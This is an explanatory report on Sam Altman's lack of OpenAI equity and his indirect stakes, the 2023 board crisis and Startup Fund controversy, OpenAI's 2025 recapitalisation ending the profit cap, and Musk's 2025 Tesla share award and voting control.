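The only estimate of Y Combinator's holding comes from an unnamed contact of Gruber's, who put it at about 0.6% of OpenAI in 2026. At OpenAI's June 2023 valuation of $27 billion, that stake would have been worth $162 million. If Altman was entitled to 1% of it, his part was about $1.6 million, or less than 0.1% of a $2 billion fortune. He would have needed about an eighth of the stake to reach $20 million. Y Combinator may have held a larger percentage in 2023, before later investors bought in. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman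 or Marcus was nearer the truth without knowing Altman's share of the fund.

The TechCrunch report also revealed a second indirect stake. Altman had once invested in a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, and the fund owned part of OpenAI. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* quotes OpenAI's reply that he had "never had any direct ownership in OpenAI", that his share of the fund was negligible, and that he learned only later of its "minimal exposure" to the company. He had sold the stake by the time of the report, but nobody disclosed when or for how much, so it is unclear whether he still held it when he testified. A forum user, BrikoX, called him "another billionaire caught lying" in *Sam Altman once owned some equity in OpenAI through Sequoia*. That goes too far if OpenAI's account is right, because Altman would not have been lying about a stake he didn't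 know he had.

Altman cannot plead ignorance about Y Combinator, since he had been its president. It helps his case that Kennedy had asked whether he made a lot of money, and that few people would call a small stake in an old fund "equity". Altman also volunteered the exception to an audience five weeks later, which someone determined to hide it would not have done. Even so, he had sworn to tell the whole truth, and he could have done so by adding one clause. He confirmed the interest in May 2026, at a trial where Musk's side challenged his Senate testimony.

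More about Altman's other investments emerged after the hearing. Fortune (2023) reported in December that the University of Michigan had made two of its largest-ever venture capital investments in funds run by his investment firm, Hydrazine. OpenAI replied that he spent only a small fraction of his time investing, was transparent with the board about it, and followed a process for managing conflicts of interest. That is the right procedure if he followed it, but the public still had to rely on the board to know what he owned and to act on it.

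"I have no equity in OpenAI" was therefore a narrow statement:

- It covered direct equity, which OpenAI says Altman has never had.
- It left out indirect stakes, including the Y Combinator interest and possibly the Sequoia one.
- It did not cover outside holdings such as Helion, or any business those companies might do with OpenAI.
- It was in the present tense, so it did not rule out a future grant of shares.
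- It did not touch on control, though Altman was chief executive and sat on the nonprofit's board.

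## November 2023 to mid-2024: the board crisis and the OpenAI Startup Fund

In June 2023, Altman told an audience not to trust him and cited the OpenAI board's power to fire him as one safeguard. The board fired him that November, but he had his job back within five days. He owned no shares in the company, so the episode tests whether a leader can hold power without owning shares.

### Who could dismiss him

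The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had the legal right to remove Altman. When it announced his dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

The board's six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board.

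The directors who removed Altman had a majority only because the board had shrunk from nine members. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of the nine as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever, but three of Altman's allies then left and were not replaced. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about Altman, told the podcast network TWiT of "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board". Altman had considerable influence over who would supervise him, but not enough to fill the empty seats. By Hagey's account, he often rejected candidates and proposed his own friends.

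### The five days

On Friday 17 November the directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman could have stayed on as an employee but quit that afternoon, as did three senior researchers, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

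By Saturday evening, angry investors were campaigning for Altman's return (Fortune, 2023). Murati tried to rehire him, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

On Monday, employees published a letter to the board threatening to resign, and perhaps join Altman at Microsoft, unless the directors reinstated the two men and stepped down. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Murati and Sutskever, who had voted for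 the dismissal and now said he regretted it.

On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) names two new directors, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman's side did not get everything it wanted, because D'Angelo stayed and Altman did not get a seat until March 2024.

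### What he had instead of shares

Of those who pressed for Altman's return, only Sutskever had a vote on the board. The others provided labour, money and computers that OpenAI could not run without.

The staff acted first, with Murati and others posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on Monday morning. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that the freedom to leave would be little protection once a company was close to AGI. In 2023 the staff's threat to leave worked against a board that included Sutskever, so OpenAI was evidently not yet at that stage.

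Employees' loyalty to Altman is hard to separate from their financial interests. Many held profit participation units, which entitled them to part of OpenAI's capped profits, and were waiting for a chance to sell some of them at a valuation of about $86 billion. If the units rose in step with the company, a holding worth $500,000 at June's valuation of $27 billion would be worth about $1.6 million at the new one. A buyer was unlikely to pay the new price if the company lost its chief executive and most of its staff. The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back quickly, but not to leave for Microsoft, since leaving would also have put the sale at risk. It went ahead after he returned.

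Investors had the same interest in Altman's return, and OpenAI would need more of their money. Microsoft was in the strongest position because it also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Researchers who leave an AI laboratory normally lose access to its computers, but those moving from OpenAI to Microsoft would have been joining the company that owned them. Microsoft could also accept either outcome. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI.

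The independent directors owned no shares in the company. According to Fortune (2023), a lawyer warned Toner that Altman's dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. She reportedly answered that even the company's collapse could "align with the mission". OpenAI's founders had wanted directors who could think that way. But the board could hold out only by letting most of the company leave, and it gave in. Altman had benefited from other people's equity, although he owned none himself.

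### A badly explained dismissal

The directors may have lost simply because employees and investors thought the board had made a mistake. In a letter threatening to resign, employees wrote that the board's process had "undermined our mission and company" and that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI employees threaten mass resignation over Altman’s dismissal*.

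The directors had explained very little about why they fired Altman. They did not even tell Murati, although her complaints about him had helped persuade them, according to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the executives said the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Shear, whom the directors had picked, threatened to leave unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Toner has said that the board acted in secret because Altman would otherwise have done "everything in his power to undermine the board". She may have been right about the danger, but the secrecy meant that nobody was ready for the decision.

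This reading is quite plausible. People with no units to sell and no attachment to Altman might well have reacted the same way, and the board might have won if it had published its evidence on Friday. But three researchers had resigned and investors had begun their campaign before anyone could know how good that evidence was, which counts against this reading.

Both explanations can be true. A leader without votes has power when enough important people back him, even if their reasons are good. This power is less secure than voting control. Ana's special share at Larkspur, the invented company, keeps her in charge even if everyone who works there comes to despise her, whereas Altman had to keep his supporters. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* goes further, arguing that he was now "subordinate to the financial interests that put him back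 in power". That probably gives the staff too little credit, but it is right that investors who could restore him might one day turn on him.

Altman worked hard to get his job back, but that doesn't settle how much he wanted this power, since many founders would have fought their dismissal whatever they thought about power. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker*, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, report that he set up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and that, by his own account, his phone records show more than 12 hours of calls a day. Altman says he was going to accept the dismissal until others fought it.

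An incident from before the dismissal is more telling. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had said no such thing. If that is accurate, Altman used a falsehood to try to remove one of the few people who could fire him, and he stood to gain control rather than money. However, he also let three allies leave the board without securing their replacements, which he is unlikely to have done if he was determined to control it.

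### The law firm's review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the events surrounding Altman's dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the previous directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that they had acted because of a loss of trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had moved too quickly for a full inquiry and had given Altman no opportunity to address their concerns.

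The lawyers also found that the announcement of 17 November accurately stated the board's reasons, which confirms that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right. The conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal" only weakly clears him, because a board may have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do so.

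OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check which of Altman's statements the lawyers examined. Two of the three directors in office when the review began had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back. Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). The board expressed full confidence in Altman, gave him back his board seat, added three other directors and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

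### Altman's legal control of the Startup Fund

One of the old directors' complaints about Altman was that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. A venture fund of this kind is usually a limited partnership, whose general partner chooses the investments. The general partner usually also takes a share of the profits, often a fifth, known as carried interest. Whoever controls the general partner therefore controls the fund, even without investing any money in it, but whether that person also profits depends on the partnership's agreements.

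OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 and said it would contribute $100 million, according to BNN Bloomberg. Entrepreneur reported that by 2024 the fund's website included the statement "OpenAI itself is not an investor". The money came from outside investors, including Microsoft. On 24 May 2023, Altman reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the fund had raised $175.25 million, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI raises $175m in funding to invest in AI start-ups* (2023) gives the number of investors as 14. The filing lists him as "Manager of the General Partner", according to Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*.

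Altman made that filing eight days after telling the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. The filing and the testimony are consistent because the fund bought stakes in other companies, such as the legal software firm Harvey.

Most people learned who owned the fund from Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund*, published in February 2024. OpenAI said that it had wanted to start quickly, that the easiest way given its structure was "to put it in Sam's name", and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. Altman therefore still legally owned the fund during the five days in November 2023 when he was fired from OpenAI. Axios asked whether he could have kept it if he had remained fired, and whether any contract prevented that, but got no answer.

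A filing dated 29 March 2024 transferred control of the fund from Altman to Ian Hathaway, who had helped run it since 2021. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. If all the growth from $175 million were profit, the customary 20% share would be $30 million. Gross assets also grow when investors add money, so the true figure could be much lower. OpenAI says Altman's share of any profit was zero.

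### Toner's charge and OpenAI's reply

In May 2024 Toner told the podcast *The TED AI Show* that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright, Fortune (2024) reports. As one example, she said he had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

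When the transfer became public in April, OpenAI had told Axios that the arrangement was temporary and "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", as Quartz reported. *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024) had already quoted a spokesperson saying much the same, and reported that regulatory filings showed Altman owning more than 75% of the fund. That figure probably refers to ownership of the entity that managed the fund, since the money came from outside investors.

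The evidence favours Toner on whether the board knew that Altman owned the fund. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, Hagey reports that a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund's profits were not going to OpenAI's investors, and that the board took months more to find out that Altman owned it. In its reply, OpenAI discussed money and how long the arrangement was meant to last, but did not claim that he had told the directors. He was not hiding his role from the public, since his name was on a public filing from May, but directors shouldn't have to search securities filings to learn what their chief executive controls.

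The filings identify who runs a fund, not who receives its profits, so they can't show whether Altman had a financial interest. The partnership's agreements would show that. OpenAI's account is plausible, and nobody has produced evidence that Altman made money from the fund. OpenAI publicly cited speed as the reason for the arrangement, while Hagey reports that Altman gave the directors tax reasons. Both may have applied. But the "temporary" arrangement lasted more than two years, and the transfer came only after the press had taken an interest.

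Toner's account of Altman's claim to independence has weaker support. OpenAI's tax return for 2022 did not count Altman as an independent director, and the board's announcement of his dismissal listed only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as independent. She may have been describing what he said in meetings, but she did not quote him. If Altman had no right to the fund's profits, his control of it did not contradict a claim to have no financial interest in OpenAI.

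The *New York Times*, as quoted by Nongaap, reported that some directors had a different concern, that Altman was using the fund to "skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure". OpenAI's reply does not address this. Even if the reply is accurate, Altman legally controlled $175 million of other people's money, in a fund that carried OpenAI's name but that OpenAI's board did not control.

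## September 2024 to October 2025: the planned equity grant and the end of the profit cap

On 25 September 2024, six months after Altman handed over the Startup Fund, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a plan to give him equity in the company for the first time. According to the unnamed sources in *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (Reuters, 2024), the plan would also turn OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control, leave the nonprofit with a minority stake, and remove the cap on investors' returns. It was unclear how much equity Altman would get, though Fortune (2024) reported that Bloomberg's sources gave a figure of 7%, worth about $10 billion.

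### A discussion, a plan and a grant

At a staff meeting the next day, Altman said there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake" and added, "There are no current plans here." This account comes from an employee who spoke anonymously to CNBC, as retold by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*. Bret Taylor, the board chair, confirmed that the directors had discussed whether to pay Altman in equity, but said they had discussed no specific figures and decided nothing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

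Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed whether the chief executive should have equity. Reuters' sources described a plan, which would mean the board had terms in mind, for example 7% released over four years. Nobody reported a grant, which would have required the board to approve the terms and the company to issue the shares.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Reuters wrote that lawyers and shareholders were still working on the restructuring, so executives, advisers or investors could have talked about 7% before the board discussed any number. Altman's denial was also narrow. He might not have called a 1% stake, which would have been worth $1.5 billion, giant, and "current" plans can change. One unnamed source told Fortune that Altman probably wanted the new structure to settle first and would then let the board and shareholders decide what he was worth, but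 the source called this a guess.

Altman's claim to own no equity was still accurate in September 2024, but it was less informative than before. He had said he held no shares because most directors needed to be disinterested. That reason would largely disappear under the reported plan, because the nonprofit's board would no longer control the company. In his quoted remarks, he did not promise to refuse shares if the board offered them.

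### What 7% would have been worth

At the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, a 7% stake would have been worth $10.5 billion. Forbes and Bloomberg put Altman's existing fortune at between $1 billion and $2 billion, so the grant would have been worth at least five times as much. Jody Thelander, who runs a pay consultancy for private companies, told Fortune that 7% would be in line with what people in similar positions receive.

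A funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). At that valuation, Altman's 7% would have been worth about $60 billion before dilution, which shrinks existing holders' percentages when a company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff. If OpenAI had increased its number of shares by a quarter in the meantime, his 7% would have become 5.6%, worth about $48 billion. In July 2026, OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the US government a smaller stake of 5%, worth $42.6 billion.

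If Altman could have had these shares and chose not to take them, he gave up one of the largest fortunes in the world, which would be good evidence that money is not his main motive. But nobody has shown that the board ever offered him any, so his lack of shares doesn't show that he turned them down. He could also still receive a grant.

### Why investors want a chief executive to own shares

At the September meeting, Altman and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, both told staff that investors were concerned about his having no equity. *Theory of the Firm*, a 1976 paper by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, gives the classic explanation for this kind of concern. It treats a manager as an agent who runs a company on behalf of its owners. The manager enjoys some rewards other than money at the company's expense, such as the respect of employees, gifts to charity and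 a bigger computer than the business needs. The smaller the manager's share of the company, the less of that expense the manager bears.

Suppose Ana, who runs the invented company Larkspur, wants it to spend $200,000 sponsoring a conference. The sponsorship would make her better known, which she values at $50,000, but would bring in no business. If she owns 60% of Larkspur, the sponsorship lowers the value of her shares by $120,000, so she drops the idea. If she owns 10%, she loses $20,000 and goes ahead. If she owns no shares, she also goes ahead, and it costs her nothing.

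Investors who expect this will pay less for Larkspur's shares or spend money monitoring Ana. Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs, which consist of the owners' spending on supervision, the manager's spending on guarantees of good behaviour, and whatever waste remains after both. From this viewpoint, it is a defect for a chief executive to own no shares, because they have nothing of their own at risk.

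Jensen and Meckling's argument implies that a leader with no money at stake is freer to spend the company's resources on influence and status, the private benefits of control, because other people pay for them. This conflicts with the popular reading of Altman's claim, though the theory can't show whether Altman does this.

The argument also has limits at OpenAI. With 7% of the shares, Altman would have borne 7 cents of each dollar the company wasted, which is a weak restraint on someone who badly wants what the money buys. And shares restrain only ambitions that cost shareholders money. If making OpenAI bigger increases both its value and its leader's influence, a grant gives an ambitious leader a second reason to expand it.

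Jensen and Meckling asked how to make managers serve shareholders, whereas OpenAI's 2019 rules were meant to stop directors from serving shareholders at the mission's expense. A chief executive with $10 billion in shares has a strong reason to avoid waste, but also to release a profitable system before it is safe. Whether Altman should own shares therefore depends on which danger is worse. At a company whose leaders think its product could be catastrophic, the danger of a rushed release deserves much more weight than it would elsewhere.

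Investors also had a more practical worry, that Altman could leave OpenAI without losing any shares. Companies usually hand over shares in stages over several years, so executives who leave early lose some of them. OpenAI relies heavily on this with its staff. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that their average stock pay is the highest of any technology start-up in history. When Microsoft announced in November 2023 that it had hired Altman, he had no OpenAI shares to give up.

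### The restructuring

OpenAI published its own proposal on 27 December 2024. A public benefit corporation with ordinary shares would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would lose control of the company. The nonprofit would become very rich by exchanging its existing interest for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

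The main reason was money. OpenAI (2024) wrote that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. It now needed far more, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the work. This was accurate, because the 2019 design had deliberately put the mission ahead of investors.

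Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded charity on the side would give the business too much room to become a "normal company", and he asked how OpenAI would divide the voting rights. Under the old structure, a board with no duty to shareholders could dismiss Altman, and had done so. OpenAI had not explained who would choose the new company's directors, so outsiders could not tell whether the plan would make Altman easier or harder to remove.

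On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. OpenAI would still remove the profit cap. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the capped structure had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies (OpenAI, 2025).

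Three days later, Altman returned to the Senate, where he had said in written testimony in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" kept the caps in place. When a senator asked about the restructuring, he replied that it would let OpenAI raise the capital it needed "but still stick to our mission", according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*.

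OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group. That implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, including about $135 billion for Microsoft's 27% and about $235 billion for the 47% held by staff, former staff and other investors. The foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later. OpenAI says the foundation will receive "significant" extra equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

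Altman received no shares, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure* (2025), which cites Reuters. This is the best evidence in his favour from the period. He had led a change that removed the cap on other people's gains, including Brockman's, and he took no stake even though a grant would have been easiest to include while the company was dividing up its ownership.

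He did benefit from the change, because the company he runs could now raise much more money. He had written in his May letter that OpenAI's services would require hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. Control over spending on that scale is a form of power, even for someone who owns no shares. But almost any chief executive in his position would have wanted the capital, so his wanting it is weak evidence about his character.

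### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024. Her department credits her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with prompting OpenAI to drop its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. If so, the foundation controls the company today at least partly because regulators pressed OpenAI's leaders to change their plan.

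Both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object. The foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation keeps its safety committee, which can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and a second foundation director had to leave that board within a year.

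The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires most of the company's directors to be independent, which excludes employees and managers. Only independent directors may sit on the committee that sets pay. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The foundation's board can still choose to give up that right.

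The California agreement requires conflict-of-interest policies but does not repeat the 2019 limits on directors' stakes and votes. Instead, its main protection on safety is a duty to ignore shareholders' financial interests. This duty applies to all directors, whether or not they own shares, and will still apply if Altman receives equity. But it is harder to enforce than the 2019 limits, because outsiders can check whether a director owns shares much more easily than whether those shares influenced the director's decisions.

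The foundation's independence is also open to doubt. All of its directors except Kolter, including Altman, joined the company's board when the new structure began. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no evidence showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, but its failure to make the dismissal last supports Weissman's view. Kolter gave somewhat more encouraging evidence in 2026, when he testified that the safety committee had used its authority to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the original restructuring plan. The campaign still calls the evidence of oversight limited.

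### One investment under both systems

Suppose an early investor put in $10 million for a 1% stake when OpenAI was worth $1 billion, and later funding rounds diluted that stake to 0.5%. The old structure capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so this investor could receive at most $1 billion, and the rest went to the nonprofit. The new structure removed the cap, so the investor keeps all the returns on the stake.

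| OpenAI sells for | Investor, with the cap | Nonprofit's share of this stake, with the cap | Investor, with ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| $500 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $852 billion | $1 billion | $3.26 billion | $4.26 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1 billion | $24 billion | $25 billion |

The table uses an invented entry price and dilution, and assumes that the investor's percentage stayed the same when OpenAI swapped capped interests for shares. OpenAI's announcements do not include the exchange rates. OpenAI may have given holders who were close to their caps fewer shares to offset the higher returns they could now earn.

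Ending the cap also removes the incentive it gave the investor to be cautious. If OpenAI doubled in value from $500 billion, the investor in the table would gain another $2.5 billion with ordinary shares, but would have gained nothing more with the capped stake.

The nonprofit was supposed to recover what it lost on stakes like this one through its 26% of the whole company. Whether it did depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let *X* be the most that all investors and staff together could have received under the caps, and *V* the price of the whole company. Suppose, for simplicity, that they would all have reached their caps at the same time. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received nothing until *V* passed *X*, and then *V* − *X*. Under the new rules it receives 0.26*V*, leaving aside the warrant and any dilution. The nonprofit is therefore better off with its shares if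 *V* is less than about 1.35 times *X*, and would have done better with the caps if *V* is more than that.

For example, if *X* were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing from a sale at $500 billion under the old rules, but would receive $130 billion under the new ones. From a sale at $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old rules, but would now receive $1.3 trillion plus whatever the warrant added. OpenAI has not published *X*, so outsiders can't calculate whether the exchange was fair.

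### Had OpenAI withdrawn its promise?

OpenAI's critics think the nonprofit gave up far too much. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and was left with 26%. He also expects it to have lost many of its valuable control rights.

The company can point to the nonprofit's gains. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks. Under the caps, it might have waited many years and received nothing. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit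 Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the largest American charity by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million that year.

Those figures rebut the complaint that the nonprofit got nothing, but OpenAI did withdraw part of its promise. It kept a nonprofit in charge but removed the limit on private gains from AGI. If OpenAI builds AGI and becomes more valuable than any company before it, the nonprofit will now receive about a quarter of that value, plus an undisclosed amount from the warrant, instead of nearly all of it. OpenAI had reserved the right in 2019 to update the arrangement, so it may not have broken any contract, but people who trusted it because of the cap have a fair complaint.

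Altman's explanation that many companies will build AGI does not fully justify removing the cap. If competition keeps any one company from capturing most of the gains, few investors will reach a high cap, so keeping it should cost them little. Investors who insist on removing it presumably see some chance of very large returns. The argument works better for later investors, whose caps OpenAI had expected to be lower, and for those who disliked an unfamiliar structure. OpenAI's claim that it could not otherwise raise enough money is more convincing, since its rivals were offering ordinary shares.

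Some critics accept that the final terms improved on the first proposal. Not For Private Gain contrasts them with the December 2024 plan for an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The improvement concerned control of the company, and OpenAI still ended the profit cap as it had proposed in December.

### No grant by December 2026

There has been no public sign of a grant to Altman, or a new proposal for one, since the recapitalisation. According to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, he confirmed in an interview recorded in September 2026 and published the following month that he held no direct equity and had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator. He also said he regretted not taking any equity.

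Little in the company's structure now prevents an equity grant to Altman. Seven of the foundation's eight directors are independent, so the board would still have a large majority of non-employees if he owned shares. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California agreement mentions equity for him. A proposed grant would go to the pay committee, whose independent members could approve it without changing any of the conditions.

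A private company can make such a grant without announcing it, but OpenAI will no longer be able to do so if it sells shares to the public. In June 2026, it filed confidential paperwork for a sale (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Altman has since postponed the sale until 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). US rules require OpenAI to publish its S-1 registration statement before the sale, listing the shares its directors and top executives own and the equity it has awarded them.

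## 2025 and 2026: Musk and Zuckerberg on wealth and votes

On 22 October 2025, six days before OpenAI completed the recapitalisation that left Altman without shares, Elon Musk was asking Tesla's shareholders to award him about 424 million new shares. According to Webull's transcript of an investor call that day, Musk said of the award that "it's not like I'm going to go spend the money". Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and Musk worried that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then lose his job. He wanted "a strong influence" over the robots and said he would not feel comfortable building them without it.

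On the same call, he described plans for a production line making a million robots a year, with later versions reaching 10 million and perhaps 50 to 100 million.

### Why the votes came with a trillion dollars

The award consisted of 423,743,904 restricted shares, which Musk keeps only if he meets certain conditions. The shares are divided into 12 equal instalments, each worth about 1% of the company (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025). Musk earns an instalment only if Tesla reaches both a market value target and an operating target, such as delivering a million robots. The whole award would be worth almost $1 trillion if Tesla met every target, according to *Tesla Trillion* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025).

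Tesla has only one class of shares, with one vote each, so Musk could not get more votes there without also getting more economic rights. He said on the call that Tesla had looked into every possible way of giving him voting control, and that a company can't create super-voting shares once it is public. Google and Meta have such shares because they created them before going public.

The size of the award fits his explanation. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) puts his stake at 15.32% of about 3,325 million shares, or 509 million. With the full award he would have 933 million out of 3,749 million, which is 24.9%. On the call he said he needed a share "in the mid-twenties". (Older stock options could take him somewhat higher.)

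Still, the new shares have economic value whether or not Musk spends it. Someone who owned 1% of Tesla before the award would own about 0.89% after Musk had earned all of it, so the award that gives him more votes would also shrink other shareholders' stakes. Musk could have offered to keep the votes and give away the shares' economic value, but he made no such offer on the call. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman accuse each other of scamming investors* that he did ask for $150 billion in damages from his lawsuit against OpenAI to go to a charitable trust.

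Unlike Altman's claim to own no shares, Musk's claim is about what he intends to do with a fortune, and nobody can check that in advance.

### The proxy advisers and the vote

ISS and Glass Lewis, the two largest proxy advisers (firms that advise investment funds on how to vote at shareholder meetings), opposed the award. Glass Lewis called it "excessively dilutive" and also recommended voting against two of the three directors up for re-election. Other opponents argued that the award gave Tesla's board too much discretion over when to pay Musk and would entrench his control.

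Musk called the two firms "corporate terrorists". He argued that index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, tend to vote as the advisers recommend, so the advisers in effect control any company that index funds largely own. He had some reason to worry about these funds, because the three biggest fund managers among Tesla's shareholders, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together held about 17%, slightly more than he did.

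But on 6 November 2025, more than 75% of the votes cast supported the award, according to the preliminary count that Grogan-Fenn reports. If that count included all of Musk's own shares and every shareholder voted, holders of about 70% of the other shares would have backed him against the advice of both firms. In 2024, about 72% of the votes from shares not owned by Musk or his brother supported an earlier award, which a Delaware judge had cancelled.

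These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the advisers run Tesla. They also weaken Musk's case that he needed protection, since the shareholders he feared might oust him had twice given him what he wanted. Those shareholders could still turn against him if Tesla did badly or they disliked what he did with the robots.

### "If I go insane"

Musk said he did not want so many votes that "I can't be fired if I go insane". In saying this, he conceded the main objection to founder control, that the person in control may make a terrible decision.

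With 24.9% of the votes, Musk would still be far from a majority, and Tesla's board could dismiss him, but shareholders would find it hard to force the board to do so. Glass Lewis notes that Tesla's directors are not all elected in the same year, so opponents would normally have to win at two annual meetings to replace most of them. Some changes to the company's rules also required the support of two-thirds of all shares. If Musk opposed such a change, it would need the support of 79% of the other shares at his existing stake, and 89% once he had earned the full award.

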